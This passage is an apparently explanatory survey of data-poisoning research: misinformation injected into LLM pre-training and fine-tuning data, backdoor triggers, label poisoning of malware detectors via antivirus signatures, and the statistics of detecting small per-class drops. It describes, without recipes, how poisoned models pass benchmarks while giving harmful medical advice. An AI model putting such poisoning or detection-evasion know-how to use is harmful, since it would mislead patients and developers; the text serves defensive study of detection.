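The researchers then reduced the dose. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles. The quote doesn't specify whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, the poisoned one would give them 10.5% of the time in the first case and 14.8% in the second.

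TechSpot also reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. Without the clean model's rate, we can't calculate the damage to the target from this figure, which may also come from a different model than the 4.8%.

The false articles made up a larger share of the Pile's vaccine material than of the Pile as a whole. If the 60 topics are about equally common, each appears in roughly 0.075% of documents. If documents are also of similar length, the poison made up just over 1% of the material on vaccines. By contrast, Jagielski and colleagues added between half and twice as many mislabeled examples as the attacked group originally had.

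So little poison may have had a measurable effect partly because of how language models produce text. A classifier reports only its highest-scoring class, so a few wrong labels can shift the scores without changing any answer. A language model usually draws each token at random according to its computed probabilities, so even a small rise in the probability of a false claim will make the claim appear in some answers.

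On five standard medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones, which the researchers had not expected, according to NYU Langone, where the team's leader works. A shortage of vaccine questions can't fully explain the similar scores, because the harm had spread to other medical subjects. Either the questions did not test for the kind of harm that appeared in written answers, or the harm was too small to distinguish from chance.

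Retraining the models to follow instructions and changing the prompts did not undo the damage. Checking the models' answers worked better. The team built a program that picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relationships between them in a verified database. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, although that figure does not measure how often it flagged correct advice.

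The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They did not carry out this attack. According to NYU Langone's summary, the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the experiments altered the Pile, and TechSpot mentions LLaMA 2 only when reporting the estimate. The estimate also assumes that the attacker needs the same share of the training data however large the dataset is, since 40,000 articles of about 500 tokens again make up 0.001%.

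### One type of request

An attacker can also poison fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small set of examples for a particular job. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 hospital patients' records and tested them on 200 others. The models had to say whether a patient should get a COVID-19 vaccine, suggest a drug, or list the tests needed for a diagnosis. The poisoned training answers argued against the vaccine, recommended taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, or added unnecessary scans.

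The harmful answers appeared for patients the model had never seen and without any special wording in the question, so the poison affected the whole type of request. The models behaved similarly on patient summaries from a second source. The table compares versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean and poisoned answers. The last three columns show how many percentage points higher or lower the poisoned version scored on three medical benchmarks.

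| Behavior measured | Clean | Poisoned | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | −3.1 | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| Recommends the dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | −0.6 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.7 |

Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that the poison caused little or no loss of general ability. Most of these differences fit that conclusion, but chance in the choice of questions would not easily explain two of them. Scores fell by 3.7 points on MedMCQA, nearly four times the standard error, and by 6.5 points on PubMedQA, about three times the standard error.

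The poison may not have caused the fall on PubMedQA. The three clean models differed by as much as 6.1 points on that benchmark, depending on which task they had learned, and the poisoned drug model scored only 0.4 points below the weakest of them. The poison is a more likely cause of the fall on MedMCQA, where the clean models were all within 1.3 points of one another and the poisoned vaccine model scored about 2.5 points below the lowest. Even so, a developer who saw only that score would have had no reason to suspect that the model now advised most patients against a vaccine.

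The models in the benchmark comparison learned only from poisoned answers, a far higher share than in the Pile experiment. In other tests, the harmful behavior increased with the share of poisoned examples, leveling off at about 75% for CT scans and X-rays. Few outsiders could supply so much of a company's fine-tuning data, so the more realistic attacker is someone who fine-tunes a public model and distributes the altered version.

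Someone with that much access may not need poisoned data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted chosen false medical facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's parameters, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. This suggests that a language model can store a false fact without getting much worse at other tasks.

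### Why the backdoor figures don't carry over

Many of the best-known results on poisoned language models concern backdoors, which do no harm until someone adds the trigger. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful questions, pairing those that contained the trigger with harmful answers and the rest with refusals. The model therefore learned to refuse harmful questions without the trigger, which are the kind a safety test would contain.

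The figure of roughly 250 documents mentioned earlier also concerns backdoors. The same work found that 100 documents were too few, and that whether the attack succeeded in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

Poisoning a topic may not follow the same rule. A trigger is usually a phrase that rarely occurs in ordinary text, so adding more clean text doesn't contradict the poison. But vaccines are a common topic, and a training set ten times as large will probably contain about ten times as many accurate articles about them. An attacker might then need ten times as many false ones, as Alber and colleagues assume in their cost estimate. If the number of false articles mattered rather than their share, 2,000 would be enough for LLaMA 2 too, and the attack would cost a twentieth as much.

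### How overall damage grows with the dose

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison lowers a language model's average quality. They measured quality by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the poison and found that the damage approximately followed a power law:

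relative rise in perplexity on clean text ≈ C × (poisoning rate)<sup>a</sup>

Here the poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The larger a is, the faster the damage shrinks as the poisoning rate falls. If the rate falls to a hundredth of its original value, the damage falls to a ten-thousandth when a is 2, to a hundredth when a is 1, and to a tenth when a is 0.5.

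The measured values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. In the simplest theory, a is 2. Training on clean data brings the model to a minimum of the loss, and a little poison moves the parameters away from it by a distance proportional to the dose. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, and so with the square of the dose.

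Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Ignoring extreme values limits the influence of the poison but also discards some of that information, and the best compromise depends on the dose. If q measures how quickly extreme values become rarer, there are two cases:

- When data are scarce relative to the number of parameters, a = q / (q + 2). A parameter sees only a few clean examples, so one poisoned example can badly distort it. Less poison means that fewer parameters are hit, but each of those is hit just as hard.
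- When data are plentiful, a = 2 − 2/q. Every parameter sees some poison, diluted by many clean examples, and less poison means a smaller error everywhere.

For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Small doses therefore do relatively more harm than the simplest theory predicts, especially when data are scarce. Simulations of the simplified model matched both formulas. The link to real language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not proved, and they warn that the law may not hold at very small poisoning rates.

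The theory predicts an average, so it does not cover harm to a single topic. If the model's loss rose by one unit on a topic that makes up 0.075% of the text, the model would become much worse at predicting that topic, but overall perplexity would increase by only about 0.075%. A developer who monitored overall perplexity would be unlikely to notice such an attack, whatever the exponent.

### Malware detectors that learn from antivirus labels

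A malware detector has only two classes, malicious and benign, but each contains many families of related programs. The companies that build detectors need labels for hundreds of thousands of files, so they often take them from antivirus programs or from VirusTotal, a website that scans each submitted file with more than 70 such programs. Outsiders who submit files can't choose the labels, but they may be able to cause a wrong one.

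*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can get false labels into a malware detector's training data by fooling the antivirus programs that supply the labels. These programs still rely heavily on signatures, which are short sequences of bytes found in known malware. A detector based on machine learning looks at broader properties of the file, such as its structure or the overall distribution of its bytes. Changing the few bytes that match a signature can therefore make the antivirus program label malware as benign, while the file looks almost the same to the detector. Inserting such bytes into a harmless program can get it labeled as malware, again with little change to what the detector sees.

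They tested 13 antivirus programs. On average, the changes made malware look benign in 91.0% of attempts. Making harmless files look malicious worked on ten of the programs, with an average success rate of 86.0%. On VirusTotal itself, the attack worked only against harmless files. Their detections rose from zero to an average of 25.9, well above the ten or so that dataset builders commonly treat as proof of malware. Detections of the altered malware fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so it would still have been labeled malicious.

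Yang, Wang and colleagues chose 30 malicious and 30 benign files that every clean detector classified correctly. They made up to 100 altered copies of each file, got false labels for the copies from the antivirus programs, and added them to a training set of about 169,000 files. They then trained eight kinds of detector on this set and tested them on the original files. The table shows the results when a file counted as benign only if all 13 antivirus programs labeled it benign. Both poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set.

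| Altered copies per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 targets | Average share of targets misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 92.1% |

At the highest poisoning level, the detectors missed 96.7% of the malicious targets and flagged 87.5% of the harmless ones. The attack's average success rate stayed at 82% or higher against six existing defenses.

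The paper's summary gives the dose as 0.06% of the training set per target, but the 92.1% result required poison for all 60 targets, or 3.7% of the set. Separate tests on single files support the smaller figure better. With 100 copies, all eight detectors accepted the WannaCry ransomware as harmless. In another test, all eight flagged a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software as malware.

Poisoning hardly changed general performance. It lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which was 97.43% without poisoning, by at most 0.15 points. These figures are averages over all five doses, so the drop at the highest dose could be slightly larger. But misclassifying all 60 targets would lower overall accuracy by only 0.12 points, because they came from a test set of about 48,000 files.

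These results concern a few chosen files rather than a whole malware family. The detectors misclassified each target because the training set contained up to 100 near-copies of it with the wrong label. Yang, Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the detectors missed other versions of WannaCry that the attacker hadn't copied. An attacker who wanted to protect a whole family would need the false label to carry over to new versions, as it did to new patients in the fine-tuning experiments.

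## Why class-by-class testing can still miss the drop

Measuring recall for each class would expose many of the attacks described so far, including some that barely change overall accuracy. But each recall is computed from only one class's test examples, and when there are few of them, chance can shift it by several percentage points. An attacker can also harm groups whose recall is not measured separately, and some failures begin only after testing.

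### How many examples a test needs

Suppose a model would recognise a share r of all possible inputs of one class, and the developer tests it on n randomly chosen examples. The measured class recall will usually differ a little from r. The typical size of this difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(r × (1 − r) / n)

If a class's true recall is 90%, the standard error of its measured recall is 0.9 points with 1,000 examples but 4.2 points with 50, the number of validation images ImageNet has per class. With only 50 examples, a five-point fall is hard to tell from chance.

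Now suppose the developer knows that recall used to be p<sub>0</sub> and wants an alarm if it has dropped to p<sub>1</sub>. The test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or it can miss a real fall. The number of examples that keeps both risks at chosen levels is:

n = [(z<sub>α</sub> × √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + z<sub>β</sub> × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)]²

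Here z<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 if the developer accepts false alarms 5% of the time. The other constant, z<sub>β</sub>, depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real fall, and is 0.842 for a power of 80%. For a fall from 90% to 85%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

With 250 test examples, the developer would flag a problem whenever measured recall was below about 87%. A similar test with only 50 examples would detect the drop in recall about one time in five.

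If the class makes up 1% of the data, a random test set needs about 25,000 examples to include 250 of that class. Detecting the same drop through overall accuracy takes far more examples, because a five-point drop in the class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. If overall accuracy started at 90%, the formula gives about 2.2 million test examples.

Many real tests are much smaller. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark of how clinical risk models treat different groups of patients, has a median of 308 test patients per group. If a tenth of them had the condition, recall would depend on 31 people and have a standard error of more than five points. The smallest group, uninsured Black patients, has 30 people in total. Groups shrink quickly when an evaluator combines several traits, as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points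 out.

A small test that finds no significant fall is therefore weak evidence that recall is unchanged. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how a company evaluates its own system, which automates decisions on whether insurers will cover a treatment. The company treats any comparison between patient groups as inconclusive if the comparison has less than 80% power.

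The formula also assumes that every example adds independent information. Ten truck pictures from each of 25 videos give a developer less information than 250 unrelated pictures. If the correlation between the model's errors on pictures from the same video is 0.2, the usual adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the developer needs 700 pictures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical tests of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A developer who estimates the standard error at half its true size would plan for only a quarter of the examples needed.

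### Testing every class at once

A developer with 100 classes has to run 100 tests. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an unharmed model will set off five alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 classes, each test has a false-alarm risk of 0.05%, and z<sub>α</sub> rises from 1.645 to 3.29. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% then takes about 660 examples per class, or 66,000 in total if the classes are equal in size. With 250 per class, the power drops from 80% to 29%.

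The correction is stricter for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A class with a true recall of 90% should produce about five errors on its 50 images. A developer testing that class alone would flag a drop at ten errors, but one who corrects for all 1,000 classes would flag it only at 16, a measured recall of 68%.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method applies the full correction to the most suspicious result, then a slightly weaker one to each result after it, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. Both detect more real drops when poison has damaged many classes. But if it has damaged only one, that class usually has to pass the same threshold as under Bonferroni, so neither method helps much.

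### Comparing two models on the same examples

These calculations assume that the developer knows the old recall exactly. In practice the developer estimates it by testing an earlier model, and that estimate has its own standard error. If the developer tested the old and new models on separate sets, each set would need about 540 examples of the class to detect the same five-point fall.

Detecting a drop usually takes fewer examples when both models are tested on the same ones, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test ignores every example that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each remaining example is equally likely to favor either one.

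Suppose a test set has 250 truck images. The old model gets 20 right that the new model gets wrong, and the new model gets 7 right that the old model gets wrong, so recall has fallen by 5.2 points. If each of these 27 disagreements were equally likely to favor either model, at least 20 would favor the old one about 1% of the time. If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the two recalls as coming from separate test sets, the probability would be about 4%.

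The required number of examples depends on how often exactly one of the models is right:

n ≈ (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × share of examples on which exactly one model is right / (fall in recall)²

The table applies this to a five-point fall. In its first row, the models' errors are unrelated, so pairing saves nothing.

| Share of examples on which exactly one model is right | Examples needed for one class | Examples needed per class, corrected for 100 classes |
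|---|---|---|
| 22% | 540 | 1,500 |
| 15% | 370 | 1,020 |
| 10% | 250 | 680 |
| 7% | 170 | 480 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it requires nothing extra, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a way to calculate sample sizes for it. Pairing helps most when the two models are nearly identical. At an accuracy of 50% and with disagreement on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, equivalent to needing five times as many questions. Kübler and colleagues compared language models with compressed versions of themselves and, on one model, detected a fall of only 0.3 points using about 20,000 questions.

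A developer who retrains a classifier will probably save fewer examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, cites findings that two networks trained separately on the same data disagree on about as many inputs as either one gets wrong. At 90% recall, that suggests they would disagree on about 10% of the class even without poisoning. If they disagree on 10% to 15%, the test would need 250 to 370 examples, which is a third to a half fewer.

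Kübler and colleagues also propose a "max drop" test, which suits damage confined to one class. It finds the largest fall in accuracy relative to its standard error, then simulates how large the largest fall would be by chance. In one compressed model, accuracy over all benchmarks fell by 0.11 points. A test on the pooled questions gave a p-value of 0.21, so a fall at least this large would occur by chance 21% of the time. The max drop test gave 0.014, which suggests a fall concentrated in one benchmark. But the team tested 13 altered models, and at least one p-value that low would appear by chance about one time in six.

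They also recommend dropping questions on which the models are unlikely to differ, which could hide the effects of poisoning. They removed almost half of one benchmark this way with little loss of useful information. The original model always answered many of those questions correctly, but a poisoned model may fail on exactly such examples. Jagielski and colleagues' worst-hit CIFAR-10 cluster had a clean accuracy of 100%, so a developer who dropped the easy pictures would have removed the ones that showed the most damage.

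### How much recall changes between training runs

A number called the seed usually controls a network's random starting parameters and the order of its training examples. When two training runs on the same clean data differ only in their seed, recall for individual classes varies more than overall accuracy does.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained each of several networks ten times to measure how much accuracy varies between runs. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.17 points for overall accuracy and 0.7 points, about four times as large, for the most variable class. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.25 points for overall accuracy and nearly six points, about 23 times as large, for the most variable class. The differences between runs came from random seeds and from the order in which the hardware added numbers.

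A five-point fall in any CIFAR-10 class would stand out from the variation between clean runs. In the most variable CIFAR-100 class, recall would fall by at least five points between two clean runs more than a quarter of the time. Much of this difference arises because CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 1,000. The variability of that CIFAR-100 class is also likely to be overestimated, because it is the largest of 100 standard deviations, each estimated from ten runs.

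Zhuang and colleagues also ran an experiment on celebrity photographs, where results varied most for rare groups. Men with the attribute that the model had to recognise appeared in only 0.8% of the training pictures. The share of these men that the model missed varied from run to run, with a standard deviation 4.6 times that for the whole dataset.

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep-Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2021) reports much larger differences. Between otherwise identical runs, software and hardware effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 points. These are the largest differences in experiments on three datasets and six networks, so typical differences would be smaller.

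A few training runs give a poor estimate of how much accuracy varies from run to run. *Sherpa* (2026) trained a language model to teach other models and repeated the training with three seeds. The students' overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, while the standard deviations for individual question categories ranged from 0.6 to 5.6 points. But with three runs, a measured standard deviation of 5.6 points is compatible with a true value from about 3 to 35.

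A model can score lower after retraining without being worse. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so their apparent advantage was almost entirely luck. Whether a run got one image wrong had almost no bearing on whether it got another wrong. If the same is true within a class, the paired test already allows for seed noise, because luck produces disagreements in both directions.

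But Jordan measured overall accuracy, so a real gain on cats could cancel a real loss on dogs. Runs also differed in real quality under some training setups, including very short training and an unstable way of fine-tuning a large version of BERT. For such models, testing on more examples gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two runs, but it can't show whether poison or an unlucky seed caused the difference.

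### Failures in groups without a label

Suppose fire engines make up 5% of a truck class, and poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on them from 90% to 40%. Recall on the whole class falls by only 2.5 points, and detecting that drop takes about 950 test pictures of trucks. If the test data labeled fire engines separately, six pictures of them would be enough.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports failures of this kind in models that no one had attacked. "Hidden stratification" is their term for unrecognised subgroups within a class on which a model's performance can differ. One model had a recall of 98.1% on hip fractures. Its recall on subtle fractures was only 90.0%, but these made up just 38 of the 643 fractures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

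Their most serious example concerned pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks diseased patients above healthy ones, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to treat the drain as a sign of disease. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and benefit most from a diagnosis.

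Testing groups chosen from patient records can still miss a drop if the records lack the relevant trait. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Recall ranged from 39% to 60% across groups when they sorted 22,281 test images by recorded traits such as sex, age and camera angle, but from 10% to 98% when an algorithm grouped similar images.

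That comparison exaggerates the hidden differences. The algorithm grouped images partly by the model's predictions, and a group in which the model nearly always predicts disease will have high recall. In the group with 98% recall, the model also wrongly flagged 98% of the healthy patients. AUC is less sensitive to this effect and ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 for patients grouped by recorded traits. The group with 98% recall had the AUC of 0.67, and the next lowest was 0.77.

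Accuracy can also hide failures within a small group. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89%, slightly above the model's overall 87%. But most of these patients were healthy, and the model found only 10% of the group's enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues could not link every discovered group to recorded traits, and two groups with similar records differed by 24 percentage points in recall.

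*Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that clinically important failures do not always match developers' records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering may also miss them. Training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so its internal representation may not separate images by the quality that causes the errors.

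An attacker who uses ClusterMatch has an easier task, because they can target any cluster on which the poison works. The developer doesn't know which cluster the attacker chose, so they would have to test all of them and correct for the number of tests.

### Missing groups and poisoned test labels

Some groups never appear in the test set. If a group makes up 0.1% of real inputs, a random test of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of including none of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an expert who lists subgroups in advance can also miss an important one, and that new treatments and diseases can make the list outdated. The latent-class attack described earlier relies on a group that the developer never thought to include.

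The test labels may also be wrong, because poison that enters a dataset before the developer sets the test examples aside will appear in both the training and test data. The effect depends on whether the attacker added mislabeled examples, as Jagielski and colleagues did, or changed the labels of existing ones, as Gupta and colleagues did.

For example, suppose a mail filter's test set contains 500 phishing messages, 100 of which imitate one bank. A clean filter catches 450 of the 500. A poisoned filter classifies all the messages about the bank as promotional but still catches 360 of the other 400, so its true recall on phishing is 72%. The table shows what the developer would measure.

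| Poison in the test data | Messages labeled phishing | Caught by the poisoned filter | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 360 | 72% |
| Attacker added 100 bank messages labeled promotional | 500 | 360 | 72% |
| Attacker relabeled half of the bank messages | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Attacker relabeled all of the bank messages | 400 | 360 | 90% |

Added examples don't hide the fall in phishing recall, because the genuine messages keep their correct labels. But the added examples count as correct answers for the promotional class, which raises overall accuracy. Relabeling removes the failures from the phishing row, and if the attacker relabels every message about the bank, the fall disappears. The poisoned filter would even score higher than a clean one, because each message about the bank that the clean filter recognized as phishing would count as an error.

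Malware detectors could have this problem when developers use the same antivirus programs to label their training and test files. Yang, Wang and colleagues could measure their attack because they tested the detectors on original files whose correct labels they knew. To measure such an attack, a developer needs a test set whose labels and origins have been checked independently of the training data.

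### Ordinary change that looks like poison

Class recall can also fall because the mix of incoming examples has changed. Suppose a filter catches 95% of familiar phishing messages and 70% of a newer kind. When the newer kind makes up 20% of phishing, recall is 90%. When its share rises to 40%, recall drops to 85%, the same fall as in the sample-size calculation, even though the filter hasn't changed.

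Running an earlier, unpoisoned model on the same new messages helps separate the two causes. If both models score 85%, the messages have probably become harder. If the earlier model still scores 90%, something went wrong in retraining, although the cause could be an unlucky random seed or a careless annotator rather than poisoning.

Keeping the same test set for years avoids this confusion but misses harm to new kinds of input. Drift can also make clean models differ more from one another, just when it makes poisoning hardest to identify. Jordan found that when the test data came from a different source than the training data, runs with different seeds varied in real quality, not just by chance.

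### Failures that begin after the test

Even a large, correctly labeled test measures the model only at the time of testing and only on the kind of input the test contains. Two attacks exploit these limits, though the experiments on them measured overall accuracy and neither attack targeted a particular class.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied models that keep learning from new data while in use. An ordinary attack on such a model lowers its accuracy step by step, which gives the developer time to intervene. In their attack, a series of poisoned updates keeps accuracy within its normal range but makes the model unusually sensitive to one later update. On CIFAR-10, that later update cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%, even though the batch behind it contained no poison. Without the earlier poisoned updates, a single poisoned batch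 lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

The validation score did not predict the collapse because accuracy depends only on the model's current parameters, not on how much the next update will change the model's answers. Two models can make identical predictions today and respond very differently to the same new data. Even a small test would make the 54-point fall obvious, but the developer has to run it after the update and before anyone uses the model.

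The size of the collapse also depended on how much the attacker could control. The collapse occurred in an experiment where Pang and colleagues limited the size of each update. In their simulation of online learning, where the attacker could make only small changes to the training images, the final update lowered accuracy by about 3 to 11 points.

Deferred poisoning can make a model fail even if the developer never updates it. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes small changes to training images that produce a model that works on clean pictures but fails easily on slightly altered ones. The loss stays low at each training image but rises steeply around it, so a little blur or noise can change the answer. A validation set of clean pictures measures the loss only at points where it is low, so it can't predict how the model will perform on pictures taken in fog or poor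 light.

On TinyImageNet, one network was 72% accurate with or without the poison, but the smallest change that one standard method needed to make it misclassify an image was about a third as large in the poisoned version as in the clean one. On CIFAR-10, another network's accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, a drop that a normal validation test would show. When He and colleagues added random noise to the test images, the clean version of that network scored 80% and the poisoned one 45%. They reported results with natural noise only for CIFAR-10, where all three poisoned networks had already lost at least five percentage points on clean images. The experiments therefore don't show a model that passes normal validation and then fails under natural noise.

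A test on altered pictures could reveal this weakness, but its result would also need a baseline. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the model's answer. With no attacker involved, that share had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds. A model may therefore be fragile because of an unlucky seed, and a developer would have to train several clean models to know how much fragility is normal.

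## How small accuracy losses become trading losses

Many trading systems predict whether a price will rise or fall and are right only slightly more often than wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that profitable price models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points. With a margin that thin, a fall in accuracy too small for most tests to detect can remove the whole profit.

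### Profit per trade

Suppose a system predicts the direction of a stock's next move with accuracy p. If it expects a rise it buys, and if it expects a fall it sells borrowed shares and buys them back later. When the price moves by m, a correct prediction earns m and a wrong one loses m, so the average gain is p × m − (1 − p) × m, or (2p − 1) × m. Each trade also costs c in fees and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Therefore:

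expected profit per trade = (2p − 1) × m − c

Traders measure such amounts in basis points, which are hundredths of a percent. If a typical move is 50 basis points and each trade costs 2, a system with 53% accuracy earns an average of 1 basis point per trade, or $1 on a $10,000 trade. At 52.5% it earns half as much, and at 52% it earns nothing.

Setting the profit to zero gives a break-even accuracy of 50% + c / (2m), which rises as the moves get smaller. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) trained three neural networks to predict whether a stock would be higher or lower five minutes later, and they were right on 65.6% to 68.3% of test examples. The paper's claim that any accuracy above 50% can support a profitable strategy holds only if trading is free. With a cost of 2 basis points, the break-even accuracy would be 60% for moves of 10 basis points, which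 all three networks exceeded, and 70% for moves of 5, which none of them reached.

The formula assumes that the system stakes the same amount every time and that its correct and wrong predictions involve equally large price moves. Many real systems stake more when they are confident, so accuracy matters most on their largest trades.

### When the errors fall on large moves

Price moves also vary in size. Suppose that 5% of trades, perhaps those made just before companies report their earnings, involve moves of 300 basis points, and the rest involve moves of 50. A system that is right 53% of the time on both kinds earns 1.75 basis points per trade. If poisoning lowers its accuracy on the large moves by 10 points, to 43%, its overall accuracy falls by half a point. The table compares this with the same half-point fall caused by errors on other trades. All the figures are illustrative.

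| Where accuracy falls | Accuracy on large moves | Accuracy on other trades | Overall accuracy | Profit per trade (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53% | 53% | 53% | 1.75 |
| Only on the other trades | 53% | 52.47% | 52.5% | 1.25 |
| Evenly on all trades | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 1.125 |
| Only on large moves | 43% | 53% | 52.5% | −1.25 |

Getting a large move wrong instead of right costs 600 basis points, compared with 100 for any other trade. In general:

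fall in profit per trade = 2 × sum over groups of (share of trades × fall in accuracy × size of move)

This is like the earlier formula for overall accuracy, except that each group is also weighted by the size of its move. The large moves are 5% of trades but 24% of the total price movement the system could gain or lose.

Errors have unequal costs outside trading too. In the earlier fraud-detector example, 40 more missed frauds and 40 fewer false alarms left overall accuracy unchanged. If the average missed fraud costs the bank $500 and a false alarm costs $10 in staff time, the bank loses $20,000 more to fraud and saves $400 in staff time.

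*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes a 2025 experiment by Kure and colleagues on insurance claims. Flipping 5% of the labels cut recall on fraud from 88% to 47%. The attacker chose examples at random but swapped labels in pairs, one from each class, which changes a much larger share of the labels in a rare class than in a common one. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims with 600 frauds, swapping 250 pairs would change 5% of all labels but 42% of the fraud labels. If the 5% in the experiment also refers to all labels, this could explain much of the fall in recall.

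### Why the loss is hard to notice

It takes about 15,400 independent predictions to distinguish 52% accuracy from 53%, based on the earlier sample-size formula for class recall and the same error risks. A system that makes ten predictions per trading day would need about six years to collect them.

A trader who looks only at overall accuracy needs four times as many predictions to detect the half-point fall in the example. The table shows that other measures detect the fall faster.

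| What the trader tracks | Before poisoning | After poisoning | Trades needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 53% | 52.5% | 61,700 |
| Average profit per trade (basis points) | 1.75 | −1.25 | 4,700 |
| Accuracy on large moves only | 53% | 43% | 3,100, of which about 150 are large |

Detecting a change in average profit takes so many trades because individual results are noisy. Each trade wins or loses 50 or 300 basis points, while the average changes by only 3. At ten trades a day, 4,700 trades take almost two years. In that time, with $10,000 in each trade, the poisoned system would have lost about $5,900 on average, while a clean one would have earned about $8,200.

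Real trading data carry less information than these calculations assume. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so a trader learns less from 38 predictions made on the same day than from 38 made on different days. A few extreme price moves can also dominate a year's profit, and they may have little to do with how good the model is.

Goldblum and colleagues point out that market conditions can also shift quickly and make a model less accurate. Competitors may copy a strategy until it is no longer profitable. A firm whose new model earns less than expected could therefore attribute the shortfall to these ordinary causes.

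Running an earlier, clean model on the same days is less useful for detecting poisoning here than it is with a mail filter, because the earlier model learned from older prices and may have become less accurate too. A poisoned new model could then do just as well. The proper comparison is with a model trained on clean, recent data, which the firm doesn't have if all its recent data come from the poisoned source.

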